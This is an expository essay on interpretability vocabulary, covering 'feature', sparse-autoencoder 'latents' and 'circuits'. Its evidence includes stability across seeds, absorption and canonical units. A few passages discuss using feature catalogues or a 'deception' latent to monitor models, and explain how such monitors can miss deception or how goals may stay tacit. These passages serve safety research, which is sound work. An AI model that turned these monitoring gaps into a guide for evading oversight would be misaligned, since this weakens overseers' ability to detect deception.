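The definition is also hardest to apply where people most need it. Curve detectors meet it easily because they appear in vision models of many sizes, but testing features that researchers see only in superposition requires a larger network that nobody has built. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote and say that it is probably important not to settle on a definition too early. They could leave the question open because they constructed the inputs in their toy experiments and so knew what the features were.

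### One word for three things

Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes three current uses of the word in *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*. A feature can be:

1. an attribute of the text or image itself, such as being in English;
2. the pattern of activity by which a network encodes that attribute;
3. an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

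Smith would keep "feature" for the first two and call the third an "SAE latent". The first two also need separate names, such as "input property" and "internal pattern". Someone studying how a model handles numbers can then ask separately whether the model has any localised pattern for them, how many dimensions the pattern takes up, and whether a latent in a particular SAE matches it. A given SAE might miss the network's pattern for numbers, or have a latent that matches no single pattern in the network.

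Smith's worry is that calling a dictionary entry a feature begs the question of whether it is interpretable or useful.

In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams collects examples of the same authors using "feature" in both of the first two senses. Olah and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something in the network, but they also mention "dog related features, including heads", and a dog's head is in the input image. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for things in the input, as when they describe a neuron "responding to a single feature", but they also call curve detectors a feature. Williams argues that "feature" conflates the vehicle of a representation (the internal state that does the representing) with its content (what that state represents).

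In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that the distinction between the two senses matters, even though context usually makes clear which is meant, because they go with different research questions. One is which things a model represents, for instance whether a language model represents real causes or only how words are distributed. The other is what form the representations take, such as single neurons or directions across many neurons. Evidence can answer one question without answering the other. For example, a researcher might show that a certain direction affects the output without knowing whether it stands for dogs or for fluffy things in general.

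Some recent papers have gone back to definitions that assume little. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as any subspace of a layer's representation space (a direction is the one-dimensional case). They treat whether a feature means anything as a separate empirical question. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, use the word for an SAE unit. They count a unit as interpretable only if it reliably activates on some human concept and manipulating it changes that concept's role in the output.

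Both definitions are sensible, but a reader who sees the phrase "coffee feature" will probably still assume the richer meaning, even though the unit may also activate on coffins, as in the title of Ronge and colleagues' paper.

### Two claims about directions and one about meaning

Even when the sense of the word is clear, talk of features can bundle several claims together. Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) separates three of them:

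- The weak linear representation hypothesis: a network encodes some or many of the features it uses as directions.
- The strong linear representation hypothesis: a network encodes all, or nearly all, of them as directions.
- Monosemanticity: each of these directions stands for one simple thing that a person could understand in isolation.

In a linear representation, features add up as they do in an SAE's decoder, each along its own direction. It helps to see what this rules out. Elhage and colleagues describe a way of packing two numbers between 0 and 1 into a single number:

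$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z}$$

The brackets mean "round down", and $Z$ is a whole number. With $Z = 10$, $x = 0.37$ and $y = 0.52$, the result is $t = 0.352$. The first decimal place stores a rough version of $x$, and the remaining digits store $y$. Both can be recovered, but neither has its own direction. A network that did this widely would be a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the sudden jumps would be hard to learn and the network would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them.

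They also note that whether a representation is linear depends on what we call a feature. If we call $t$ itself the feature, the example becomes linear. So researchers can test the strong hypothesis only if they say in advance what counts as a feature. Otherwise they can always defend it by choosing odder features.

The strong hypothesis implies the weak one for any network that uses features at all, but otherwise the three claims are independent. Finding thousands of meaningful directions supports the weak hypothesis without showing that the network uses nothing else. If a network had only simple, nameable directions but did much of its computation in some other format, monosemanticity would be true and the strong hypothesis false.

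Smith's example of the reverse is a loop counter. Suppose a program doubles a number five times and uses a counter to track how many doublings it has done. A network might keep such a counter along a single direction, as the strong hypothesis requires. But the counter runs from one to five whatever number goes in, so it isn't a property of the input or of the output. Sorting inputs by the counter's value would reveal nothing, and a person would have to understand the program to understand the counter.

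The logical point holds even if nobody finds such a counter in a language model. It matters in practice because researchers commonly judge a direction by reading the texts that activate it most. In doing so they assume monosemanticity, so they are likely to treat something like a loop counter as noise.

### The case against the strong feature hypothesis

Smith calls the strong linear claim and monosemanticity together the "strong feature hypothesis". If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe what a network computes. This would be very useful for safety, because people could check the catalogue for anything dangerous. Elhage and colleagues raised this possibility but noted that a model that understands the world will need to represent bad behaviour even if it never behaves badly. They suggested that it might be more useful to show that features for deception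 play no part in certain computations.

Smith doubts that many researchers would defend the full hypothesis if someone spelled it out, but he complains that their methods and plans often rely on it anyway. He has three main arguments against the hypothesis.

One problem is that there is no clear notion of a simple concept. "Dog" could be simple, or it could be a compound of all the breeds. If "greyhound" is simple too, it is unclear which of them should have a direction. Dictionary size makes this worse. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with a large enough dictionary could instead learn nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red circle". In the extreme case, it could learn an entry for every example. Smith compares this to Borges's character Funes, who remembers everything and gives each number its own name,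 which defeats the purpose of a number system.

This argument is strong against the idea that there is one correct catalogue. It is weaker against the idea that directions can be meaningful, since Smith grants that one direction can be more monosemantic than another. We don't need a list of all the simple concepts to see that a direction for Arabic text is easier to understand than a neuron that responds to citations, web requests and Korean.

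Smith borrows Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. He thinks that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, which can vary from one computation to another. When he looked at how some small language models handle relative clauses, he found several latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The texts that activated those latents most strongly suggested that many of them did something more specific. Labels based on those texts would have missed what the latents did in the sentences he was studying. This was an informal observation, not a full experiment, but it gives some reason to doubt that one label can describe a latent in every context.

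The third argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the assumption that a system can only use knowledge it has written down inside. If we explain how a person chooses a legal chess move by saying that they consult a mental picture of the board, we still have to explain how they choose a move on the mental board, which is almost the same problem. The explanation eventually has to end in something that simply behaves correctly, which Dennett called tacit representation. For example, a player or a program can reliably move knights correctly without containing any statement of the rule.

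Smith applies this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Suppose AlphaZero prefers move A to move B because a very deep search gave A better results on average. Some value in the program records the choice of A, but the reasons for it may not be readable from any one place, because they are spread across the whole search.

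If a model's goals were tacit in this way, someone could inspect every feature and never find them. That is a serious problem for the catalogue approach to safety. But the example only shows that tacit representation is possible. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that its designers wrote, and most language models have nothing like it built in. It is an open question how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit.

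Smith makes a related point about explanation. If we are told that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature", we learn something about where the information ends up, but not how the network got it. A feature that only checks for Arabic letters is very different from one that is sensitive to grammar.

### The case for features

None of this cancels the evidence that many directions are meaningful. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues studied word embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words, and found that simple arithmetic on them made sense:

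$$v(\text{king}) - v(\text{man}) + v(\text{woman}) \approx v(\text{queen})$$

The same pattern held for other pairs, such as uncle and aunt, which suggests that one direction corresponds to gender. Nobody designed the model to have this direction. Smith himself considers the weak hypothesis well supported.

Steering, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, adds causal evidence. Arditi and colleagues (2024) also made models refuse requests by adding a vector to the activations. It would be surprising for changing activations along these directions to have such specific effects if the directions were only a convenient way to describe the data.

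But steering doesn't always work. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They reproduced basic feature extraction and steering, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe can read a property accurately from a direction even when steering along that direction doesn't reliably change behaviour. So successful steering is good evidence about the direction tested, but steering fails too often to assume that it will work on another direction.

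There are also theoretical reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. A neuron computes a weighted sum, so it responds more strongly the better its input matches the pattern of its weights. If an earlier layer has stored something as a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step, which it couldn't do with the packed digits above. Elhage and colleagues add that giving different features different directions may help a network generalise from fewer examples. Superposition addresses the objection that a layer has too few dimensions for everything a model has learned.

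These are good reasons to think that networks often use directions, but weaker reasons to think they use only directions, since a model with dozens of layers can store information in one form and convert it to another in later layers.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* (ICML 2026) provides the most direct recent support for a strong view. It starts from the hypothesis that a fixed set of basic features exists. If so, larger SAEs should recover the same features as smaller ones and add new ones. This held for SAEs trained on two large embedding models, which turn text into vectors. SAEs trained on different data also shared features, as did SAEs trained on the two models.

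This work has the merit of making predictions that could have failed. Still, stability doesn't prove that the features are basic. SAEs may agree partly because they share a training objective, and different models may pick up the same regularities because they learn from similar text. The results also don't establish whether directions account for everything the models compute.

Smith now thinks his essay was too cautious. He would say that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong, and he thinks the regress argument probably refutes any version that includes monosemanticity. The argument is that a concept feature can't explain how a model understands the concept if the feature itself has to do the understanding. He is more open to a version in which directions are the network's main internal format and don't have to mean anything to people, but he remains sceptical of that too.

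His impression is also that researchers increasingly use SAEs to explore and debug models, and that fewer now expect them to uncover the true variables. But the work on atomic features shows that some researchers still hope they will.

### Whether features are atoms of meaning

If features are real units, they might be relevant to an old question in the philosophy of language about where words get their meanings. Holists think a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Atomists think each basic unit has its meaning independently of the rest. A third group thinks complex meanings are built from simpler parts, as "bachelor" might be built from "unmarried" and "man".

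Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, rejects the idea that SAE features are the parts of a word's meaning. On this view, the vector for "king" might be a sum of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", which together make up its meaning. The view challenges holism, which language models had seemed to support because they place words with similar meanings near one another and seem to capture meaning through those distances.

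Grindrod argues by analogy that an SAE's features need not be the parts of an activation just because the SAE can rebuild the activation by adding them together. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical, and you could rebuild a great many words by combining them. The words would share these columns because of how they are printed, which has nothing to do with what they mean.

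SAE features seem interpretable, unlike strips of paper, so Grindrod looks at some real ones. He takes the word "growing" from the start of *Moby-Dick*, in "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth", and an SAE for a very small model. The four features that contribute noticeably are for forms of the word "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. Together they give a fair summary of the word's role in the sentence. But the feature for "grow" contributes the most, and it is hardly a simpler part of the meaning of "growing". Grindrod chose this as an unusually clean case. A random sample from an SAE for Gemma 2, a small Google model, included features for air conditioning systems, sports injuries and the keyword "namespace" in computer code, which don't look like basic components of other meanings.

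An SAE's dictionary is a flat list of entries, each with its own label and no stated relations to the others. This looks atomistic, but SAEs produce flat lists by design, so it is no evidence that meaning comes in independent units. Grindrod also points out that features sit near others with similar meanings. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, the feature for Helen Keller is close to the one for Jane Goodall. He concludes that holism is still tenable, with features belonging to the same network of similarities as words.

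That conclusion depends on the features being countable. A network of similarities needs separate nodes, but directions are continuous, so there is always another between any two. Grindrod answers that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". This is plausible, but it rests on intuitions about meaning rather than a test of the model. The closeness of Keller and Goodall doesn't refute atomism either. Even if each feature had its meaning independently, a model might place similar ones together because that is useful for predicting text.

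## "Latent": the variables that sparse autoencoders produce

In 2024 Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models. The accompanying report, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), explains that earlier papers, including some of the team's own, had used "feature" both for the entries of an SAE's dictionary and for whatever the language model itself uses. The report calls the learned dictionary entries "latents" and keeps "feature" for what the model uses, which it describes as a hypothesis.

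The new word "latent" lets someone report that an entry is active on words beginning with S without claiming that Gemma has a unit for such words. Gemma may have one, but it may instead have a single structure for initial letters that the SAE has split, or store spelling in a form that no single direction captures.

Even Google DeepMind has not changed its wording completely. The same report refers to "more than 30 million learned features", and the company's *Gemma Scope* web page describes a feature to the public as a detector that lights up when the AI recognises a concept. But *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) repeats the definition of "latent" for the Gemma 3 SAEs.

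### Hidden causes, latent spaces and dictionary entries

Statisticians used "latent" long before anyone built an SAE. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains patterns in what people do observe. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a general ability lay behind all the marks. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of this work, writes the observations $x$ as

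$$x = \Lambda z + \varepsilon$$

where $z$ holds the latent variables, $\Lambda$ sets how strongly each one affects each observation, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The causation runs from $z$ to $x$: if a pupil's ability changed, the marks would change too.

"Latent" keeps this meaning in causal representation learning, the study of how to recover the variables behind raw data such as pixels. In a video of colliding balls, the latent variables might be the balls' positions and speeds, which exist whether or not an algorithm finds them.

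Engineers usually use "latent space" to mean only the space of a network's intermediate activations, especially the compressed codes inside image generators. The coordinates of that space needn't be the causes of anything. Lieberum and colleagues also use "latent" this way when their abstract calls the language model's own activations "latent representations", but a few pages later they use the word for the SAE's entries.

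An SAE calculates its latents from the activations, so the arrow runs from $x$ to the latent. The latent isn't hidden, since anyone with the dictionary can read off its value. But it is linked to the statistical meaning, because SAEs are a fast approximation to an older method called sparse coding. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse coding assumes the data are sums of a few underlying items. If a network's activations arise in this way, and the SAE finds the right items, its latents are estimates of latent variables in the statistician's sense. Otherwise, they are only a compact code for the activations.

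This makes "latent" a slightly risky choice for a neutral word. Someone trained in statistics could take it to mean a hidden cause, and the renaming was supposed to leave open whether these variables are hidden causes.

### Why sparsity can favour the wrong units

The arithmetic behind Smith's example of coloured shapes shows how an SAE can go wrong while doing exactly what its training objective asks. If the six directions for colours and shapes each have length 1 and are perpendicular to the rest, the network's activation for a blue square is

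$$x = c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$$

A dictionary with those six directions needs two active entries, each with a value of 1. The sparsity penalty is the sum of these values, 1 + 1 = 2.

A dictionary could instead have nine entries, one for each combination. The entry for "blue square" has the direction $(c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$, where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives it length 1. That entry alone rebuilds the activation if its value is $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only about 1.41.

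Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, so their reconstruction error is the same. The penalty is lower for the nine combinations, although the data were built from six parts. Some newer SAEs limit the number of active entries instead of adding up their values, but this also favours the combinations, which need only one active entry per activation instead of two. All nine entries would also be easy to label, so a researcher looking at the texts or images that activate them would see nothing wrong.

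The result depends on every input having exactly one colour and one shape. Suppose blue sometimes appears with no shape at all. The best that the nine-entry dictionary can do is to activate its three blue entries equally. If each one contributes $b$ of blue and $b$ of its own shape, the squared error is

$$(1 - 3b)^2 + 3b^2$$

This is smallest at $b = 1/4$, where a quarter of the activation's squared length is still missing. The six-entry dictionary makes no error and uses one entry. So data in which the parts also occur separately push an SAE back towards learning the parts. How far this happens with real text has to be measured experimentally.

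### Canonical units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions that latents would have to meet to count as a network's own units, which it calls "canonical". The set of units must be unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

Researchers already had reason for doubt, because one latent in a small dictionary often becomes several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. This happened with San Francisco in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues also found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, that became three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting like this might be harmless.

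Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones to find out what larger dictionaries add. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2. An inserted latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. They found many latents of both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Some of the duplicates resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

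The review draft of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had to rebuild each direction from 2,304 entries, using about four at a time. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

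This is strong evidence against treating a latent as indivisible just because it has a neat label, but weaker evidence about how GPT-2 represents Einstein. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and it has the same built-in preference for sparse sums as any other SAE. Being able to rebuild something from shared pieces also doesn't show that it was made from them, as Grindrod's strips of paper illustrate. Leask and colleagues don't rule out canonical units, but they doubt that simply training larger SAEs will find them.

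### Absorption

Splitting can also leave gaps in what a latent detects. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied how SAEs handle the first letters of words. Latent 6510 in a Gemma Scope dictionary seemed to detect words that start with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", even though Gemma could correctly name that word's first letter.

Another latent, number 1085, was active on "short" instead. Its direction pointed towards "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed a similar amount. Chanin and colleagues found that setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. The effect almost disappeared when they first removed the part of the latent that pointed towards "starts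 with S". They call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

The arithmetic is the same as for the coloured shapes. If "short" and "starts with S" each have their own direction, the sparsity penalty is 2 for using both entries and 1.41 for using one combined entry. But here the combined entry replaces the one for "short", so the dictionary doesn't have to grow. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features and an SAE with four entries. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

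Absorption also reveals a difference between a latent's encoder and its decoder direction, which people tend to treat as one. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the decoder direction, while the glossary in the review draft by Leask and colleagues uses it for the encoder and decoder together. In the toy model, the general latent's direction was perfect, but its encoder had learned not to activate whenever the more specific feature was present. So a latent can have the right direction and still be an unreliable detector. That would be a serious problem for anyone who used a "deception" latent as an alarm, because the texts it missed wouldn't appear in a list of the texts that activate it most.

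Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their real-model experiments mostly concern spelling, where the right answers are easy to check, so they don't show how common absorption is for more abstract concepts.

### Training the same dictionary twice

An SAE starts from random weights, so training it again from a different random seed is a direct way to find out how much its latents depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with two SAEs of about 32,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The researchers paired up the latents so as to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity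 of at least 0.7. (Identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0.)

Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were for a dictionary of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each still appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

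The threshold isn't especially strict. In the coloured-shape example, the directions for "blue square" and "blue" have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, so they would narrowly count as a match. Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that often fewer than half of the latents recur, though broader groups of related latents may be more consistent.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the same latents as another SAE. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on reconstruction, but only 2% of its latents were strict matches for latents in the reference. That share rose to 29% with 50 million tokens.

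### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent in one SAE reappeared in the others. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In the main experiment, about half of the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable.

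Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. (The larger number was meant to compensate for unstable latents being active less often.) The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation and fragments of words.

Results varied with the SAE's design. A ReLU SAE has the penalty on the sum of its values. A TopK SAE has no penalty but keeps only the $k$ largest values for each token, and a JumpReLU SAE sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. The table gives Gerasimov and colleagues' results for these designs, with dictionaries of the same size and a similar number of active latents.

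| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable design was therefore the worst at reconstruction. Allowing more active latents also reduces stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs at each of three settings and found that 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. The layer had only 512 dimensions, so a description with 256 active latents is hardly sparse.

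Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the directions of the unstable latents, although they rarely matched one by one, together covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE. The likely explanation is the same as for Locatello's round cloud of points. If several features share a plane, many pairs of axes describe the plane equally well, and each training run produces a different pair.

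They checked that this could happen by building artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

So if two SAEs trained from different seeds divide the same plane differently, the plane may well be a property of the network even though neither set of axes is. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than the artificial case, because the unstable latents there spread over far more dimensions than a single plane has: roughly 60% of those available, compared with 80% for the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

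Lan and colleagues found a similar pattern earlier, in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), when they compared how whole dictionaries arrange their latents rather than whether each latent has a close counterpart. Two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same layer of a small Pythia model had an average similarity of 0.376, where an SAE compared with itself scores 1. Lan and colleagues consider this similarity notable, though it clearly leaves a lot of room for differences.

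### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A more basic check is to train an SAE on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Researchers often have a language model describe a latent, then test whether the description predicts the latent's activity on new texts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) showed that latents from random networks can do well on such tests too.

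Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent for that word. The description of the latent would be accurate, but it would describe the text and not anything the network had learned. A good score therefore doesn't show that training produced the latent, let alone that the network uses it.

Stability across seeds is a better test than a convincing description. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, although many still had convincing descriptions. They call this a "dead-salmon" baseline, after a study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show activity.

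### When there would be only one right dictionary

The experiments so far suggest that SAE latents are not canonical, but they can't show that canonical units don't exist. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, worked out conditions under which they would. Suppose the activation for a text $x$ is exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where the $a_i$ are directions, the $z_i(x)$ say how strongly each feature is present, and at most $K$ features are present at once. Suppose also that the directions are different enough for the features to be recoverable from the activation. The last condition is that the data are rich: every set of $K$ features occurs together somewhere, in varied amounts.

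Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary can then describe the activations exactly with fewer active entries at a time. Any dictionary that does so with fewer entries in total must sometimes use at least twice as many active entries at once. Any that does so with the same number of entries and the same limit on active entries must be the same dictionary, apart from the order of its entries.

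The coloured shapes don't satisfy the last condition, because red and blue never occur together and the amounts never vary. This is why nine combinations could do better than six parts. Ordinary language also has many mutually exclusive alternatives, so it's unclear how closely a real model meets the condition.

Peng and colleagues have a further theorem for cases where one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". It predicts that a general feature may disappear as dictionaries grow but should return once they are large enough. They tested this on two embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and put figures on the overlap between dictionaries mentioned earlier:

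- About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary.
- Between 26% and 59% of latents were shared by SAEs trained on different kinds of text. For principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15%.
- For word prefixes, places and species, the SAEs recovered general and specific features best at the two largest sizes. In some cases a general feature did fade at medium sizes and then come back.

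These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that latents are arbitrary. They also conflict with the work on absorption less than they appear to, because the public Gemma dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues examined had at most about 65,000 latents, and the general features did best at 65,000 or 131,000. However, an embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so the same pattern may not hold inside a model that writes text. Also, almost a third of the latents in the 4,096-entry dictionaries did not persist.

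### Each design suits a particular geometry

All of this assumes that concepts have a structure an SAE can pick out. Hindupur and colleagues show that different SAE designs make different assumptions about that structure. A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary through activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. In a TopK SAE, only the $k$ largest latents are active, which suits concepts that differ in angle. But TopK activates the same number of latents for every input, so it works badly if some concepts take up more dimensions than others.

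A network might use a single direction to record an item's place in a list, with a value of 1 for first, 2 for second and 3 for third. A ReLU latent that is active above 1.5 would respond to both second and third, and no single latent of this kind could respond to second alone. Researchers have found real cases that don't fit the simple picture, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

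Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and on activations from real models. SAEs missed concepts whose arrangement didn't match their assumptions. SpaDE, a new design built to handle both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimension, recovered concepts that the others missed. They conclude that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all".

That claim is a little too strong, because several latents together can sometimes carry information that no single one does. In the list example, latents for "above 1.5" and "above 2.5" would together be enough to work out which item is second, but anyone who reads the latents one at a time would miss this. Choosing the right SAE is also circular, because it requires knowing how the network arranges its concepts, which is what people use SAEs to find out. Better engineering alone won't remove this problem.

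### Dense latents

The best case for latents comes from some that researchers had suspected were junk. SAE training is supposed to produce latents that are rarely active, but some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens and are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these dense latents come from the training process or from the model.

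They took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2, removed the subspace of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect. If dense latents were just a quirk of SAE training, the new SAE should have produced them again.

Some latents also have a clear function. Certain ones track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. For another, there is evidence about how the model uses its direction. Setting that latent to zero noticeably changed how spread out the model's predictions were, and freezing a later step that rescales the activations reduced this effect.

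Yet the same study shows why "latent" is still a better word than "feature" for these entries. Dense latents mostly come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent both directions along a line. The SAE therefore creates two entries for what seems to be a single line in the model.

A fixed label would also be wrong for some pairs. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along this pair and asked an AI judge which side the result resembled. The judge was unsure 4% of the time when given examples from the same text, and 71% of the time when given examples from other texts.

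Frequently active latents also complicate how researchers evaluate dictionaries. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents with the largest share of the total activation were harder to interpret and more often duplicated one another. A simple average over thousands of latents hides this because it gives latents that are almost never active the same weight as those that are always active.

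### Better training

Researchers have several ways to make latents more repeatable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many SAEs, removed duplicates, and used those that recurred most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, so latents can be made more stable with little loss of accuracy, at least by someone with enough compute to train several SAEs first. Lim and colleagues could predict fairly well from a single training run which latents would be stable, and this may reduce the compute needed.

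After the usual training, McDougall and colleagues adjusted a few of their SAEs so that replacing the original activations with the reconstruction would also change the model's predictions as little as possible. This makes the latents more likely to capture information that later layers use. The release also includes SAEs trained from extra seeds for some layers, so that others can check which latents recur.

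The same team added a penalty on latents that activate very often. The penalty makes a dictionary easier to read, but if Sun and colleagues are right, it also discourages the SAE from showing something that is really in the model.

A latent that recurs across seeds, dictionary sizes and SAE designs has passed a test that many latents fail, but the network may still not use it. PCA also gives essentially the same directions every time it runs on the same data, and few researchers would call those directions the network's own units.

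## "Circuit": the claim that part of a network does the job

To explain how a network gets from its input to its answer, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that performs that computation. A latent doesn't explain this, even if it is stable.

The formal definition starts from a computational graph, which is a diagram of everything the network computes. Its nodes $V$ are operations and its edges $E$ are connections, so an edge $(u, v)$ means that $v$ takes the output of $u$ as an input. In a transformer, the nodes are usually the MLP layers and the attention heads, several of which make up each attention layer. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, define a circuit as a subgraph

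$$C = (V_C, E_C), \qquad V_C \subseteq V, \quad E_C \subseteq E$$

whose edges connect the input to the output.

This definition has almost no theoretical commitments, because any path through the network satisfies it. The commitments come from what people add to it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph "responsible for some behavior". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes it as the minimal subgraph that explains the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more cautiously, for any sparse subgraph that recovers much of the model's performance, and acknowledges that the result depends on the method.

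### What the comparison with wiring adds

Applied to a neural network, the word "circuit" also suggests separable parts, fixed wiring, one function per part and a single correct diagram, none of which follows from the definition of a subgraph. These assumptions come from electronics. An engineer can take a capacitor out of a radio, test it on a bench and put it back. The capacitor has one job, the wires stay where somebody soldered them, and one diagram is correct because somebody built the radio from it.

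Neuroscience, the other source of the word, gives less support to this picture. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, but permanently destroying the region caused only a temporary deficit. The immediate effect came partly from disturbing other regions, so it was a poor guide to what the silenced region did.

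Fixed wiring is doubtful in transformers because the prompt determines which earlier tokens an attention head takes information from. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that different sentence templates for the same task gave systematically different circuits.

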